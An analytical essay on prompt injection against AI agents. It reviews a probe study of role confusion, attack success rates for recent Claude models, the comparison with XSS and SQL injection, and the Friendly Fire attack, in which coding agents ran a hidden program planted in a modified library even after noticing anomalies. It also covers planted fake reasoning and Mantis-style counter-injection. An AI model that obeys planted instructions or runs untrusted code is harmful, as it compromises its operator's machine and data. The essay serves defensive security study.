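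The text a chat model receives contains markers that assign each passage to a role, such as the user, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat tool output as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines whether a model's internal state reflects these markers or just the way the text sounds.

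The team couldn't answer this with ordinary conversations, because text marked as the user's usually sounds like a user too. Instead, they put passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

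Next they took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside the markers for tool output, where indirect injections arrive. If the models relied on these markers to identify who wrote the text, the probe should have stopped classifying the messages as the user's. In the four models tested, the probe still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

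This confusion also predicted whether an attack would succeed. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around a fixed command to steal a file, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They hid the resulting prompts in web pages and asked an agent to summarise the pages, 1,000 times in all. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of similarity to the user's text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

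Another of their attacks planted fake reasoning written in the target model's style. It succeeded 61% of the time across the models tested, but only 10% of the time when another model had reworded the same argument in a different style. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

These results fit the attack on CAI, where the planted text imitated a message to the system. They also suggest that the data label may have failed just because it was too weak to outweigh text that sounded like an instruction. This is simpler than Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's explanation that the label made the text seem more trustworthy.

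This is the best evidence for their view that models lack a reliable boundary. But the problem it shows is in what the models have learned, which training could in principle change. Ye and colleagues leave open how to achieve a clean separation, and they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

### What training has achieved

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than the 2025 results suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous model, Opus 4.8.

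In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5, or nearly so, on every injection test it included, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has also improved, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

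A fixed flaw in the transformer can't explain why success rates vary this much between models. Still, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as an independent trial. The rate also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported results for the older Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had still succeeded by that point.

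If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios were probably very hard to exploit and others quite easy. An attacker who can choose the scenario will look for the easy ones, so an average across scenarios understates the danger.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can identify the text as coming from a tool, or it can detect a resemblance to attacks it saw in training. Both produce a low attack success rate on a test, but only the first should protect against an unfamiliar attack. They think current defences rely mostly on the second, and they cite human testers who routinely broke models that had near-perfect test scores.

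A security agent may also benefit less from this training than a browser agent, because its operator has told it to exploit what it finds. Among the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 was the most willing to help with legitimate security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. A model's willingness is useful to penetration testers, but also to attackers who hope to hijack it.

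### Is prompt injection like XSS?

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning expect prompt injection to follow the same course as cross-site scripting (XSS), because in both cases a system confuses data with code. They expect it to take decades of coordinated work to address, as XSS did.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparisons of this kind are dangerous. He was mainly objecting to the comparison with SQL injection, an attack on websites that use the database language SQL. If a site builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The site sends the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

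David C puts XSS in the same group as SQL injection, because browsers also process data and instructions differently. A site can convert the special characters in a reader's comment so that the browser displays the comment instead of running it. A language model makes no such distinction, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or labelling some text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. OpenAI had reached a similar view by the same month, according to The Decoder.

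If this is right, the XSS comparison is too optimistic. SQL injection became rare after its peak around 2010 because developers slowly adopted better defaults and methods that worked reliably. Decades of work on prompt injection might only make it less frequent. The comparison is still a useful warning about timing, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most applications before dealing with the risk.

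David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program whose privileges an outsider can use by tricking it. On this view, developers should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what the model can do. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, once CAI had read a hostile server's page, it could do only what the server's owner could already do, which doesn't include running commands on the tester's machine. A disposable container without keys would satisfy the rule, but a test run from inside a company's own network would usually break it.

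David C also recommends monitoring, partly because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and will leave failed attempts in the logs. This helps less with CAI because its code is public. An attacker can practise on a private copy and contact the real agent only once the attack works.

### Evidence from other agents

The paper's experiments used only CAI, so the best evidence that the weakness is general comes from Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute's 2026 attack on coding agents. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5.

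The researchers modified a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographical locations. They added a script that appeared to run ordinary security checks but also launched a hidden program, together with a decoy that made the program look harmless. A short note in the library's documentation recommended running the script. When a user asked for a security test of the library, the agent read the note, inspected the files, judged them safe and ran the script.

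Both agents were in a mode in which a second AI model approves routine commands and refers only risky ones to a human, but this didn't stop the attack. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't part of the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't have to change it for the other models, which suggests that the two companies' agents share a weakness.

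AI Now's researchers say they repeated the attack successfully numerous times, but they don't say how often it failed, so its success rate can't be compared with the results for CAI. The attack does show the limits of standard tests. Attackers defeated Opus 4.8 only 5.5% of the time in Gray Swan's test, yet this attack, which was written for a different model, got it to run hostile code. Claude Code did stop a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of another library had planted an instruction to delete code. Ye and colleagues would expect this pattern if models mainly resist attacks that look familiar.

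Friendly Fire also complicates the explanation that models confuse data with instructions. The note was the kind of documentation that many honest projects include. An agent could correctly treat it as information from the library's author, conclude that the script was the normal way to test the library, and run it. A hurried human developer might do the same. Even a perfect boundary between roles would not have been enough, because the agent also had to judge whether to trust what the author wrote.

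### Do the economics favour attackers?

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that one attack technique can compromise thousands of systems, while defenders have to block every technique. They list this "quantified economic asymmetry" among their contributions, but they measured success rates and times, not what an attack costs, what a hijacked agent is worth or how many agents would visit a hostile server.

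Such a measurement would need to compare an attack's cost with its expected return. The return is roughly *pNV*, where *N* is the number of agents that visit a honeypot, *p* is the probability that each is hijacked, and *V* is the value of a hijacked agent to the attacker. The attack is profitable if the return exceeds the cost. If defenders lower *p* from 91.4% to 2%, the attacker needs about 46 times as many visitors to earn the same return. Isolation reduces *V*, because an empty container is worth very little. Defenders can therefore make attacks unprofitable without blocking all of them.

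The paper's own results also weaken its claim that defence is economically unsustainable, since the guardrails added almost nothing to running costs. The larger expense, which the paper doesn't estimate, is probably updating them as attacks change. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's argument about the attacker's costs is stronger, because the text of an attack is cheap to copy and, as Friendly Fire shows, may work on several products without changes.

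Defenders can also exploit the weakness when the intruder is an AI agent. The 2024 paper *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* introduced Mantis, a system that sets up decoy services and plants instructions in their replies. The instructions can trap an attacking agent in pointless work or lead it to compromise its own operator's machine. Mantis was over 95% effective in its developers' tests. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, by Heckel and Weller, explored the same idea in 2024.

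Those results come from 2024 models and are now mostly of historical interest. Training that protects a penetration tester from hostile text also protects a criminal's agent from defensive text. Defenders can avoid this with decoys that don't give instructions. For example, a fake account that raises an alarm when anyone logs in will catch any agent that tries the password, however well its model resists injection.

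### Unsafe without comprehensive defences

The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on the argument about transformers, because an agent that often follows hostile text and can run commands on its operator's machine is unsafe to point at a hostile server, whatever makes it follow the text. The cause does matter for future agents, since better training could reduce a learned weakness even if it never removed it.

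Whether a defence is "comprehensive" is harder to assess. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning treat their four layers as comprehensive and say that stopping all 140 attempts proves effective defence is feasible. They also call the protection fragile, since new model capabilities may open new ways around it. That warning deserves more weight than the claim of feasibility, because their tests did not cover the two flaws later found in CAI's tools.

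AI Now goes further and advises against letting any AI agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code. It doesn't accept human approval as a solution, because people who approve commands all day stop paying attention. Taken literally, this advice would rule out agents like CAI. David C takes the more practical position that developers should reduce the risk as far as they can and avoid language models where they can't tolerate what remains. By that standard, running a test from a disposable container may be acceptable even if running it from a company laptop isn't.

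Alias Robotics later became less confident in guardrails. *When Documents Become Attack Vectors*, an unsigned company post, calls input scanning and prompt-level guardrails insufficient. This criticism applies to much of the 2025 defence, but not to its sandbox or its checks on commands. The post asks instead for an enforceable separation between data and the logic that makes decisions.

The post also calls the weakness architectural, but there the word refers to the design of the whole agent, which a developer can change. In the 2025 paper, it referred to the transformer. In the company's simulations, some agents treated planted instructions strictly as data, others noticed them but kept to their original task, and others obeyed. The post doesn't give the number of agents in each group or name the models they used. If some agents consistently resisted, though, the weakness isn't equally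 severe in every system built on a language model.

The post promotes CAI as a way to enforce this separation but doesn't explain how CAI would do so. CAI's rule that the model must treat outside content as data, added in April 2026, is itself a prompt-level guardrail.
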